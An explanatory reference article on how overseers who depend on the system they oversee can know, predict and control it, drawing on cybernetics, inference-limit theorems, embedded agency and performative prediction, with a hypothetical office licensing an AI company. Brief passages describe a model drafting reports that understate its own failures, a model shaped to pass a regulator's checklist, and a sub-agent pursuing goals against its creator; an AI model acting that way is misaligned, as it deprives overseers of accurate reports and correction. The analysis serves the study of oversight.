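# Oversight of socio-technical systems by overseers who are part of them

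## What does it mean for an overseer to be part of the system?

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines whose joint behaviour nobody can understand by looking at only one part. Examples include hospitals, banks, railways, and a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) together with its suppliers and customers. An overseer of such a system is a person or body that watches it, judges it against some standard and can cause someone to correct it. Inspectors and regulators do this as their job, while company boards and voters do it part of the time.

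Most overseers are part of the system they oversee. A bank supervisor works largely from the bank's own records, may have started out in banking, and can start a run by publicly doubting the bank. Philosophers, engineers and political scientists have each studied how much this matters and what anyone can do about it.

### The usual picture

Diagrams of oversight generally put the overseer above the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI systems by separating a task layer from an oversight layer. In its hospital example, the task is to find acute bleeding in a head scan. The task layer includes the AI tool that highlights suspect regions, the radiologists who read scans with its help, and the protocols they follow. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance,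 software that flags possible misdiagnoses, and the working time the hospital sets aside for oversight.

The overseers monitor the task, assess the risk against their goals, decide what to do, and intervene in it, for instance by overruling a reading or suspending the tool for some group of patients. Then they monitor again. This loop works only if the right information reaches the overseers and they notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some action has to be feasible at the time.

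The diagram doesn't show where these things come from. It would look the same if the vendor of the scanning tool also wrote the software that flags its errors, or if the senior radiologist had learned what a normal scan looks like during ten years of reading scans with the tool. Gaube and colleagues recognize much of this. They note that the boxes stand for roles, so one radiologist may both use the tool and oversee it. They warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, and that a hospital creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Their template for practitioners includes a line for technological dependencies. But they treat these points as difficulties within a two-layer arrangement and keep the arrangement itself. That simplification is reasonable while the overseers get most of what they need from elsewhere,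 but it becomes less so as more of their tools, money and ideas come from the layer below.

Oversight also differs from control, although laws and standards often treat the two as the same. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on the management literature to separate them. One definition in that literature describes control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and another describes oversight as monitoring what others do without doing it oneself. They conclude that control works before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight mostly works afterwards or at the level of policy, by detecting failures, repairing them and changing incentives. Oversight also includes reviewing whether the controls themselves work as they should. For example, the electronics that meter fuel into an engine are a form of control,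 while the right to have a person review an automated decision is a form of oversight. Overseers still need some control if they want to prevent a failure.

Whether an overseer is part of the system depends on where someone draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory in which machines make a product and a person at the end of the line rejects defective items. Management can treat this as an automated line overseen by a human, or as a single socio-technical system with a human in the loop, in which the inspector is one of the components. The choice can affect how the company runs the factory. A manager who sees the inspector as a component is more likely to ask how often the inspector makes mistakes.

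It is also harder to say where "outside" would be in the second drawing. In oversight, an outside view is a position from which someone can judge a system without depending on it for information, resources or standards. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, to mean predicting a case from the record of similar cases.) Perhaps nobody strictly meets this definition for a system they live with, so it works better as a scale. An auditor paid from a public fund is further outside than one paid by the client, even if both read the same ledgers. Working in another building does little to make someone an outsider, since a consultant who does so may still depend on a client for nearly everything she knows about it.

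### Four ways of being inside

An overseer can depend on a system in at least four ways, which overlap in practice. This classification is this reference's own, and it is useful mainly because different kinds of dependence need different remedies.

Causal dependence comes from the overseer acting on the system. When a head teacher sits at the back of a classroom, her presence changes the lesson she sees. The teacher has prepared more than usual, and the children are quieter. Her written comments will also change next month's lessons.

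Informational dependence comes from learning about the system through the system. A family judges a care home largely by what the staff tell them on the telephone. The staff may be entirely honest, and the family still hears only what the staff noticed and thought worth mentioning. (Theorists of embedded agents, which are agents that form a physical part of the world they model, study the limiting case.)

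An overseer is materially dependent on a system when they earn their living from it. A surveyor who checks houses for buyers may get most of her work through an estate agent, who earns a commission only if the sale goes through. This arrangement can matter even if she never softens a report, because the agent may send less work to surveyors who stop too many sales.

Formative dependence means that the overseer got her concepts and aims from the system. For example, a cook who comes to run the kitchen where she trained will judge its hygiene by the idea of "clean" she learned there.

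These forms of dependence can occur separately. An astronomer depends on the stars for information but doesn't affect them and isn't paid by them. Some forms have fairly simple remedies: a parliament can fund a regulator out of taxes, and an inspector can arrive unannounced. Formative dependence looks harder to remedy, because a cook who checks her own standards will use those same standards to do it. Checking more carefully won't help her much, but working in somebody else's kitchen for a month might.

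Some of an overseer's ties to the system are necessary or useful. An overseer must by definition be able to cause a correction, so she needs a causal tie to the system. Other ties often give her knowledge. A radiologist who works with the scanning tool every day is well placed to notice when it starts behaving oddly, and a surveyor who has done forty houses in the same street knows which of them have damp. Deciding whether to cut a particular tie is therefore partly a matter of weighing the knowledge or ability to intervene that the overseer would lose against the distance she would gain.

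### A licensing office

In a hypothetical case that combines the four, a government office of 20 officials licenses a company that develops AI. The office uses the company's model to draft its reports. Half of the office's technical staff used to work for the company, and the company's licence fees fund the office.

The usual picture, with this office in a box above the company and one arrow coming up and one going down, leaves out some of the ways the two affect each other. Suppose an official suspects that the model understates a certain kind of failure. She asks for a report, and the same model writes the first draft, which gives those failures one sentence in an annex. A colleague who spent six years at the company reads the draft and finds nothing odd, because people there always wrote up such failures that way. If the office suspends the licence anyway, it loses the company's fees and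 perhaps its drafting tool, and with them much of its capacity to find out whether the suspension was right. Meanwhile, the company has been training and testing the model with the office's checklist in view, so the office's past decisions have helped shape the model it is now trying to judge.

Nobody in this story lies or takes a bribe, so the usual protections against corruption, such as rules on gifts, would not prevent any of it. The former employees are probably the people who know which records to ask for. If the office dismissed them, gave up the model and found other money, it might gain a lot of independence but lose much of its understanding of the company.

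### Where the question comes from

The best-known image for the problem is Otto Neurath's comparison of people seeking knowledge to sailors who must "rebuild their ship on the open sea" and can never take it apart in dry dock. Neurath was a Viennese social scientist and philosopher. He had some experience of rebuilding a system from within, having run the central planning office of a short-lived socialist government in Bavaria in 1919. He later helped to lead the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted a scientific account of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* recounts that members of the Circle disagreed about the observation reports against which scientists test their theories. Some looked for reports secure enough to serve as a foundation, and Neurath used the image of the ship in 1932 to reply that there are none.

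Neurath applied this to observation itself. In his model report, Otto's record at 3.17 is roughly that at 3.16 he was thinking that at 3.15 Otto perceived a table in the room. The wording is clumsy because it includes the observer and the times, which lets other people ask whether Otto was hallucinating and strike the report out if it conflicts with too much else that they have reason to believe. In an earlier version of the image, from 1921, Neurath wrote that sailors who remove a beam must replace it at once, using the rest of the ship as support. Similarly, an overseer can question any of her standards while relying on others, but she cannot question all of them together. Critics have objected that a real ship sinks if it loses a plank at sea, and that shipwrights do this work in dock. The objection may have some force for institutions, where some repairs might be impossible while the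 system is running.

Neurath was writing about knowledge in general, but Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a reason why knowledge of society should be especially hard to get from within. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he argued that exact science had succeeded where the observer and the phenomenon are only loosely coupled. Astronomers are too small to disturb the stars, and physicists are so much larger than atoms that, for the most part, only the average behaviour of enormous numbers of them matters. Social scientists have neither advantage. An investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market, and Wiener doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had studied would be quite the same afterwards. Social scientists also live on the same scale as the people they study and care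 about the same rises and falls, which he thought makes them "too much in tune" with their objects to be good probes. In the terms above, the first problem concerns causal dependence and the second is close to formative dependence. Wiener was responding to friends who hoped that the methods of natural science, including his own, would soon do for society what they had done for the material world. He did not want to abandon the social sciences, but he expected their results to have little numerical precision.

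In a 1967 address quoted on the website of the American Society for Cybernetics (2010), the anthropologist Margaret Mead suggested that the society use its own methods to examine itself as a system, with its own requirements, constraints and possibilities of growth. She asked whether it had the right people, and "When are we likely to need either death or transformation?" By the society's own account the proposal received little attention, and it mostly lapsed. The title that Heinz von Foerster, the editor, gave the printed paper, "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", did catch on. He went on to distinguish the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems, in which the observer has to appear in her own description. The latter flourished as a theory and is now usually known as second-order cybernetics.

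The anthropologists Bateson and Mead (1976) explained the difference with a drawing in *For God's Sake, Margaret*, an interview with the publisher Stewart Brand. An engineer draws a line round a box, marks what goes in and what comes out, and works on the box. Gregory Bateson held that Wiener's science was about the whole circuit of organism and environment, and told Brand that "you are part of the bigger circuit". He remarked that the lines round the box are only conceptual, and Manheim and Homewood's two drawings of a factory show much the same thing. Pangaro's *Invitation to Recursioning* reports a pun on this choice by von Foerster, who came to attack the idea of objectivity itself. He said that people may choose measures that make them appear "apart from the universe", or measures that acknowledge that they are "a part of the universe".

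Recent writers have returned to the question because machines now do some of the overseeing. *Self-governing systems* (2025), by researchers at Imperial College London and Stanford, deals with groups of people and AI programs that make, change and enforce their own rules with no external authority. One of its examples is a shared office in which a program that manages energy switches off the lights and heating, and the people who work there switch them back on because they want light and warmth. Everyone available to settle the rule is a party to the dispute. The paper lists eight features that such a group's rules need for the group to last. It also raises a worry, which goes back to Wiener, that the AI may be acting for somebody outside the group whom the members cannot see, in which case power over the system would lie outside it.

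In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Rebecca Johnson similarly argues that a test of an AI model intervenes in a loop of machines, people and institutions, and helps to produce what it appears to record. Some of the evidence comes from asking LaMDA, a Google model of 2022, nearly the same question about the importance of family in different words, such as "important" and "unimportant". The answers diverged, which shows that the tester's wording affected the result. It is less clear whether this supports the larger claim, because sensitivity to wording is also a familiar kind of measurement error, and Johnson's own benchmark reduces it in a familiar way, by averaging over paraphrases. So an evaluator who is part of the loop can still correct for some of their own influence on it.

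The officials in the licensing office would need to know how far such corrections can go. Can they get an outside view of the company, given everything they draw from it? If they can get only a partial one, how should people in their position design oversight? And can they build their intentions into the office firmly enough to last after all 20 officials have left?

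## How much can an overseer know about a system that contains it?

An overseer who is part of a system is smaller than the system, and that alone limits what she can record about it. Suppose a full description of the system takes n bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question, and her memory makes up m of those bits, with m smaller than n. The system then has 2ⁿ possible states, and her memory has only 2ᵐ. If n is three and m is two, eight states share four records, so at least two different states leave her with the same record. On average, each record corresponds to 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ states. Buying another filing cabinet wouldn't remove this limit for the licensing office, because the cabinet would become part of the system too, and n would grow along with m.

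The argument assumes that every combination of bits can occur, but regularities in real systems rule most of them out. If one switch works all the lights in a building, a single bit describes them all. A small overseer could therefore hold a complete record of a large system if it were regular enough. She is bound to miss something only when the system can take more states than her records can distinguish, and the argument doesn't show whether she will miss anything important.

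### Measuring from inside

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it develops deterministically or partly by chance.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the core of the theorem in terms of pairs of states. Whatever an observer concludes must show up somewhere in her own state, for instance in her brain or her notes. If two states of the whole system differ only in parts outside her, her own state is the same in both, so she reaches the same conclusion and can't tell them apart. The theorem requires at least one such pair to exist. For example, a stocktaker's clipboard shows the same count whether or not a colleague removes a box from the shelf just after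 she has counted it.

*Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021), a critique of an interpretation of quantum theory that draws on Breuer, fairly objects that it is unclear why anyone would expect a measuring apparatus to determine the state of a system that contains it from its own state alone. Even an apparatus that could record everything outside itself could not show, by its own state alone, whether the record was accurate. The critique concludes that the theorem's real-life consequences are uncertain. Bookkeepers already face one of them, though. A ledger may list every asset a company owns, but nobody can establish from the ledger alone that the assets exist, so somebody has to check the warehouse.

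### Questions about one's own answers

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) asked what any device can reliably find out about a universe that contains it. His definition is abstract enough to cover observing, predicting and remembering. A device has a setup, which includes how it is configured and what question it is to answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both depend on which of the universe's possible histories is the actual one. The device "infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does it have this value?" in every history with that setup.

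This asks very little of a device, as a small example in Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, makes clear. It has only three possible histories:

| History | Setup | Device's answer | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers whether the value is 1, giving yes in history a and no in history c. With setup 2, it correctly answers no to whether the value is 2, but only because history b is the only history with that setup. The device still fully meets the standard. Because the standard is so lenient, a device that fails it would also fail any stricter one.

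For every device that answers yes-or-no questions, there is some question it can't reliably answer. One is whether its own answer will be no, since either answer would be wrong. More computing power or different laws of physics wouldn't help. Nor would programming in the correct answer beforehand, because the device still has to give an answer of its own. Such a question can also look ordinary. Suppose a computer will display yes or no at eleven o'clock. Each state of the world in which it displays yes will lead to some state at noon. The computer can't reliably answer whether the world at noon will be outside this set of noon states, even though the question seems to be only about noon.

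Aerts, in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, similarly concluded that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. He counted an observation as perfect only if it would be correct whatever state the observed thing was in. Otherwise, he pointed out, an observer who always reported yes might be right about half the time without observing anything. For example, an inspector who passes every restaurant is right about the ones that deserve to pass, even if he never inspects them.

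Wolpert's result about pairs of devices is closer to the situation of a regulator and a company. Suppose each tries to predict the other. Someone asks the regulator, "Will the company's answer be yes?" and asks the company, "Will the regulator's answer be no?" If the regulator answers yes and is right, the company has answered yes, so the company is wrong. If the regulator answers no and is right, the company has answered no and is also wrong. They can't both be right, however clever they are. The proof assumes that any setup of one device can occur with any setup of the other, so both questions can be asked at once. Under that assumption, at most one device in any group can infer all the others. But if one party partly controls which questions the other gets, each may be able to infer the other.

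Adding more devices to cover the gaps in the first cannot close every gap. Wolpert considers the demon that the mathematician Laplace imagined, an intellect that knows every force and position in nature and can therefore predict everything, and then a team of such demons with an "overseer demon" that picks the right one for each question. The whole team, overseer included, also counts as a single device, so there is a question it cannot answer correctly. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) derives severe restrictions on self-observation and self-control from a general model of physical interaction. These restrictions also apply to systems that gain a higher-level component for watching or controlling the rest.

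Despite these limits, an overseer may still be able to learn a great deal. Wolpert also proved that for any given quantity there could be a device that infers it, and he remarked that the limits often don't matter because people want answers to particular questions, not all questions. A second device can sometimes answer a question that the first cannot. For example, an outside reviewer may be able to predict reliably whether the licensing office will say no, even though the office can't reliably answer the same question about itself. There will also be a question the reviewer can't answer, but it will be a different one and may be one that nobody needs to ask.

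### Agents inside their own world

An overseer has to decide what to do as well as know about the system. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes why theories of rational choice have trouble with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy has no controller and is smaller than her world. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, so parts of her can change or break.

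Existing theory fits agents like Alexei. One well-known model, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the action with the best expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so the model gives the agent more computing power than anything in the environments it considers. No comparable theory exists for agents like Emmy, and Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into four problems. They were writing about artificial agents, and the institutional versions below are this reference's own.

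Decision theory has to explain how an agent can compare actions when its own action is just another fact about the world. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five. The usual calculation of the expected value of taking the ten divides by the probability of taking it, which is zero.

A more elaborate version does worse. This agent searches for proofs about what its actions lead to, and it takes the five if it can prove the statement "if I take the five, I get five, and if I take the ten, I get nothing." If a proof existed, the agent would find it and take the five. The statement would then be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in logic anything follows from a false supposition. By Löb's theorem, a statement is provable whenever one can prove that a proof of it would make it true.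 Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

A government office can get stuck much as an agent reasoning by Löb's theorem can, though no office reasons that way. If an office has never refused a licence, it has no record of what happens after a refusal. It may keep renewing licences because everyone there believes a refusal would be ruinous, and nothing in its experience will correct that belief. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one remedy, which is to ensure that an agent takes each action with some probability. They also warn that actions taken by accident may be a poor guide. An agent that turns right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits will associate turning right with disaster. Similarly, an office that suspends licences only during a crisis will find that suspensions coincide with crises.

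The problem of embedded world-models is that an agent that is part of the world has to think with models that fit inside the agent. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in, but an embedded agent can't hold even one complete world in its head, so the true one is never on its list. A bank supervisor who has sorted past failures into five types is in much the same position when a sixth type occurs. Sometimes the categories themselves no longer apply, as when an agency whose statute defines a vehicle by its driver has to deal with vehicles without drivers.

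Robust delegation concerns an agent that creates a successor more capable than itself. Each has all the power in one sense, the creator because it decides what to create and the successor because it understands much more. A parliament that sets up a specialist agency faces a mild version of this problem. It writes the mandate, but within a few years the agency's staff know far more about the field than any legislator does. The parliament would like the staff to pursue what it meant by the mandate and to accept correction when it changes its mind.

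The problem of subsystem alignment is that an agent's own parts can work against it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent to make money to fund this. The sub-agent then proposes plans that would make more money by destroying the world. In an office, a unit with a target for clearing the backlog of applications may start to treat difficult questions as a nuisance.

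This last comparison also marks a difference. Emmy begins as a single agent and has to stay one, whereas an institution begins as a collection of people with purposes of their own and may never become a single agent at all. On the other hand, it can use archives, courts and other people's expertise, so it isn't confined to one head. Nor are the four problems impossibility results. Demski and Garrabrant present them as obstacles that nobody yet knows how to overcome in theory, and people get by in practice without the theory. (Most people do take the ten dollars.)

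### Having enough responses

An overseer who knew everything about a system might still lack the means to control it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, stated in his law of requisite variety that a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the distinct disturbances it faces. The management theorist Stafford Beer later applied the law to the design of organisations.

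In its simplest form, the law is another counting argument. Suppose that 12 different disturbances can strike a system, that the regulator has four responses, and that different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes. The regulator must then use at least one response for three or more disturbances. These disturbances lead to at least three different outcomes, so no strategy can bring the number of possible outcomes below three.

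For example, without cooling, a boiler might overheat by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, depending on the day. The operator has four settings, which cool it by 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees. The best she can do is keep it between 1 and 3 degrees too hot, by using no cooling when the excess is 1 to 3 degrees, the 3-degree setting when it is 4 to 6, and so on. She would need 12 settings to get the same temperature every day.

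All this assumes that she can read the gauge. If she hears only "low" for 1 to 6 degrees or "high" for 7 to 12, she can use only two settings, and at least six outcomes remain. Poor information therefore limits control in the same way as a lack of responses. The licensing office, by contrast, might know of dozens of things that can go wrong at the company but have only four ways to respond: a warning, a fine, a new condition and a suspension.

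However, the law's assumptions are easy to forget. If thick insulation makes several disturbances end in the same temperature, the boiler absorbs some of the variety itself and the operator needs fewer settings. If being 3 degrees too hot does no harm, four settings are enough. An overseer told that she must match the full complexity of a system could reasonably ask how many of its possible outcomes are unacceptable.

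### Does a good regulator need a model?

A regulator that has to match its responses to disturbances may also need to contain a model of the system. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a theorem to this effect, although the theorem proves a weaker claim than the one in the title. More than 1,700 works have cited it, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

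The system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how widely they scatter, is as low as possible. If an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by shifting some probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one, so it would not have been optimal. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them. Its response is then a function of the system's state, which is all that "model" means in their theorem.

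The boiler operator satisfies it. Her setting depends only on how much the boiler would overheat, and it reduces 12 possibilities to four. People would not normally call this a model of a boiler. The criterion of success is also odd because it considers only how much outcomes vary, so a boiler that is 40 degrees too hot every day meets it perfectly.

Conant and Ashby also distinguished regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to the causes of errors. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin sense the cold, and its blood gets warmer without cooling first. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all variation, because an error has to occur before it acts. Much oversight works this way, which may be the best an overseer can do if she can't see the causes.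 But she should then expect some failures even when she does her job perfectly.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth calls the original paper's opening "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He points out that a regulator that merely copies the system's state to its output would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator sees this state perfectly. A reader's comment on the post quotes the mathematician John Baez, who had got stuck on the paper and complained that it doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion.

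Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator only some evidence about the state and has it maximise expected utility, so that it aims for good outcomes and not just steady ones. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had worked out the probability of each possible state from the evidence and acted on those probabilities alone. Wentworth was unsure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, but *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case. However, a regulator could produce the same responses by following a long list of rules, without having a model.

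Wentworth shows when a regulator must really store a model by adding a delay between observation and decision. Suppose an inspector visits a factory in spring and takes notes. In autumn someone asks her to make a decision about the factory, and she has only her notes and the question to go on. She wants the shortest notes that will still let her make the best decision, whatever the question turns out to be. Her notes needn't distinguish between two possible visits that would justify the same beliefs about the factory, because those beliefs lead to the same decisions. But if the range of possible questions is rich enough, her notes must distinguish between visits that would justify different beliefs, because some question would call for different decisions. The shortest notes therefore encode exactly the probabilities she should assign to the factory's possible states, so they deserve to be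 called a model.

This version is more useful because its conditions are explicit. The regulator has to decide optimally, information has to arrive in stages, storing it has to use scarce resources, and later questions have to be varied enough. Inspectorates meet some of these conditions but hardly ever the first. The last condition matters because an inspector who only ever has to report whether the fire exits are clear can discard everything else she saw. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks without an apparent model. They take this as a sign that the 1970 theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted setting, and they develop the intuition behind it differently. An overseer seems to need a general understanding of the system mainly because she doesn't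 know what she will have to decide next.

### From the theorems to an overseer's work

Oversight rarely requires a complete description of the system. A hall of 1,000 on/off switches has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but an overseer who only wants to know how many are on can walk past them with a ten-bit counter, which can count up to 1,023. Similarly, a random sample of 400 files will usually give the share of faulty ones to within about five percentage points, whether the archive holds ten thousand files or ten million. Neither the counting argument nor Breuer's theorem rules out either task. The results can still be wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as somebody flipping a switch after she has passed it or the company choosing which files she sees.

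Logical problems arise when a question is partly about its own answer. Suppose a caretaker must show how many lamps are lit in a building, using a row of lamps in the building that displays the number in binary. If two lamps are lit elsewhere, no display is correct. To show 3 she lights two more lamps, which makes four. To show 4 she lights only one, which makes three, and no other number works either. She can avoid the problem by leaving the display out of the count, and overseers can often make a similar exclusion. For example, an office can assess a company's fire safety without assessing its own filing system. When it does need to know whether its own reviews are reliable, it can ask someone else, who will not run into the same contradiction.

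The theorems do rule out some goals. No office can keep a complete and current record of a varied system that includes the office, and none can guarantee that it will be right about everything, including its own next verdict. Adding a supervisor inside the office doesn't change this. A supervisor from outside has a better view of the office, but the same limits apply to the larger system that includes her, which matters only if she too is supposed to know everything.

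These limits don't excuse poor oversight. They apply equally to diligent and negligent inspectors, so they can't explain why one finds more faults than another. They also concern only the causal and informational ways of being inside a system. Breuer's and Wolpert's results don't cover an overseer's financial dependence on the company or the fact that she learned there what counts as a fault, and those ties may well harm oversight more in practice than the limits do.

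Wolpert's result about two devices that try to infer each other is probably the closest to everyday regulation. A licensing office wants to predict how a company will respond to its decisions, while the company works hard to predict those decisions. They can't both be guaranteed to be right. Wolpert rejects the stronger claim that a prediction can never account for its own effects, since engineers routinely build control systems that do so. The office can therefore aim for forecasts that are right most of the time. It can also commit in advance to what it will do, so that it no longer matters whether the company predicts it correctly.

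## What happens when the system reacts to being overseen?

The company can respond to every forecast or verdict that the licensing office publishes. A system is reflexive if its behaviour changes in response to what people say, measure or predict about it. Companies, schools and electorates are reflexive, whereas the weather isn't, since a forecast of rain doesn't affect the clouds. If an overseer forgets this, publishing her conclusions about a reflexive system may make them false.

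### Can a published prediction come true?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can defeat themselves (recounted in Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will win 60% of the vote. Some of her supporters decide that she doesn't need them and stay home, so she wins 55%. If the pollster had foreseen this and announced 55%, fewer would have stayed home and she would have won 57.5%. Each correction seems to bring a new reaction. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani describe this infinite regress as why people came to doubt that correct public predictions were possible.

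The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls that same year, showed that a published prediction can still come true after people react to it. If P is the published prediction and R(P) is the result after people react, the prediction comes true when R(P) = P. Such a prediction must exist if R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, and bounded, meaning the result stays within fixed limits.

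For a vote share, some prediction must match the result, provided the result changes without jumps as the prediction changes. If the pollster publishes 0%, the result can't be lower than the prediction, and if he publishes 100%, it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some point in that range. In the example, the pollster should publish about 56.7%, which he can find by solving P = 85 − P/2 instead of working through the regress. For several quantities at once, both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

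Real votes come in whole numbers, so a result does jump a little, but small jumps cause only small errors. Large jumps are more serious. Suppose a school publishes each pupil's chance of finishing and gives a tutor to anyone below 50%. A certain kind of pupil has an 80% chance of finishing with a tutor and a 40% chance without one. Publishing any figure below 50% gets the pupil a tutor and makes the true chance 80%, while publishing 50% or more leaves it at 40%, so no published figure can be correct. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) describes a different obstacle in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

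### Why existence is not enough

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even if an overseer knows a correct prediction exists, she would need to know the whole reaction to find it, including how far people will believe her. If voters in the example only half trusted the pollster and so reacted half as strongly, the right figure to publish would be 58%. The pollster's past errors affect how much people trust him, so the right figure may change from one election to the next.

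There can also be more than one correct prediction. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. In his model, a forecaster facing enough hermits can make a correct public prediction without knowing how many people believe it, as long as a correct private prediction is possible. This works because people revise their expectations after each error. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If they fully believe the supervisor, they will make either prediction come true, that everyone will withdraw or that nobody will. A supervisor who correctly predicts a run may have destroyed a sound bank, so the accuracy of a prediction is a poor reason for her to publish it.

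### Learning by refitting

An overseer who doesn't know how the system will react to a forecast could publish one, see what happens, and adjust. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

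In their framework, the overseer chooses a setting θ for her model, and each θ produces its own distribution of data. A setting is performatively stable if no other setting would have lower error on the data that this one produces, so she has no reason to refit. A setting is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each setting is judged on the data it would itself produce.

Suppose the licensing office forecasts that the number of incidents a company reports will change by θ percent next year. The average change is then 10 + eθ percent, where e measures how the company reacts to the forecast. If e is 0.5, a forecast of more incidents makes staff more willing to report them. If e is −1.5, the same forecast makes managers clamp down hard. Each year the office sets θ to the average change it has just seen, which is the best fit by squared error.

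| Forecast | e = 0.5 | e = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 refit | 10 | 10 |
| After 2 refits | 15 | −5 |
| After 3 refits | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| After 4 refits | 18.75 | −16.25 |
| After 5 refits | 19.375 | 34.375 |

With e = 0.5, the forecasts approach 20, where the forecast and the result agree. With e = −1.5, there is also a stable forecast, 4, but each refit moves the office's forecast further from it. In practice something would limit the swings, but the forecasts might then alternate between those limits forever. If e were 1, the result would always be ten points above the forecast, so no stable forecast would exist. The 1954 theorem doesn't exclude this case, because it assumes a bounded reaction and this one grows without limit.

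Perdomo and colleagues' general condition depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can move per unit change in θ. The other two describe the loss, or penalty for error. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum rate at which the slope of the loss steepens as θ moves, and smoothness, β, is the maximum rate at which that slope changes as either θ or the data move. If ε < γ/β, refitting is sure to settle on a single stable point, because each refit multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the office's forecasts settle if e lies between −1 and 1. The paper also shows that if any of the assumptions fails, there are cases in which refitting never settles.

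The office can sometimes do better by moving only halfway to each new average. With e = −1.5, its forecasts are then 0, 5, 3.75 and 4.06, and they soon settle at 4. Half steps wouldn't help if e were 2, because the reaction would push every forecast further in the direction it was already moving.

### Accurate forecasts can be bad ones

Stable forecasts, which come true once people have reacted to them, are not always optimal, meaning they don't always have the lowest average error. A version of the paper's coin-tossing example shows this. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are in a risky group and half in a safe one. If the bank forecasts a 50% default rate for everyone, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. For each point the bank moves a group's forecast above or below 50%, the group's real default rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable forecasts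 are about 76.7% and 23.3%. But the bank's average squared error is lower if it forecasts 90% and 10%, which makes the real rates 80% and 20%. Each forecast is then wrong by ten points, but the borrowers have become more predictable, partly because the forecasts pushed more of the risky group into default.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal settings lie close together when the reaction is weak enough relative to the strong convexity of the loss. But the optimal setting is optimal only for that loss, so a bank that cares about its borrowers as well as its error rate has to include both in the loss.

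Perdomo's 2025 paper makes it much easier to find forecasts that come true. An overseer can learn them efficiently without knowing how the system reacts to her forecasts, even if that reaction changes abruptly as the forecast changes. She updates her forecasting rule after each outcome, using a method that works against any sequence of outcomes, then randomly picks one of the rules she has used. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so quadrupling the observations roughly halves it. Perdomo also cites a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues, who proved that forecasts settle in one particular problem with several competing forecasters.

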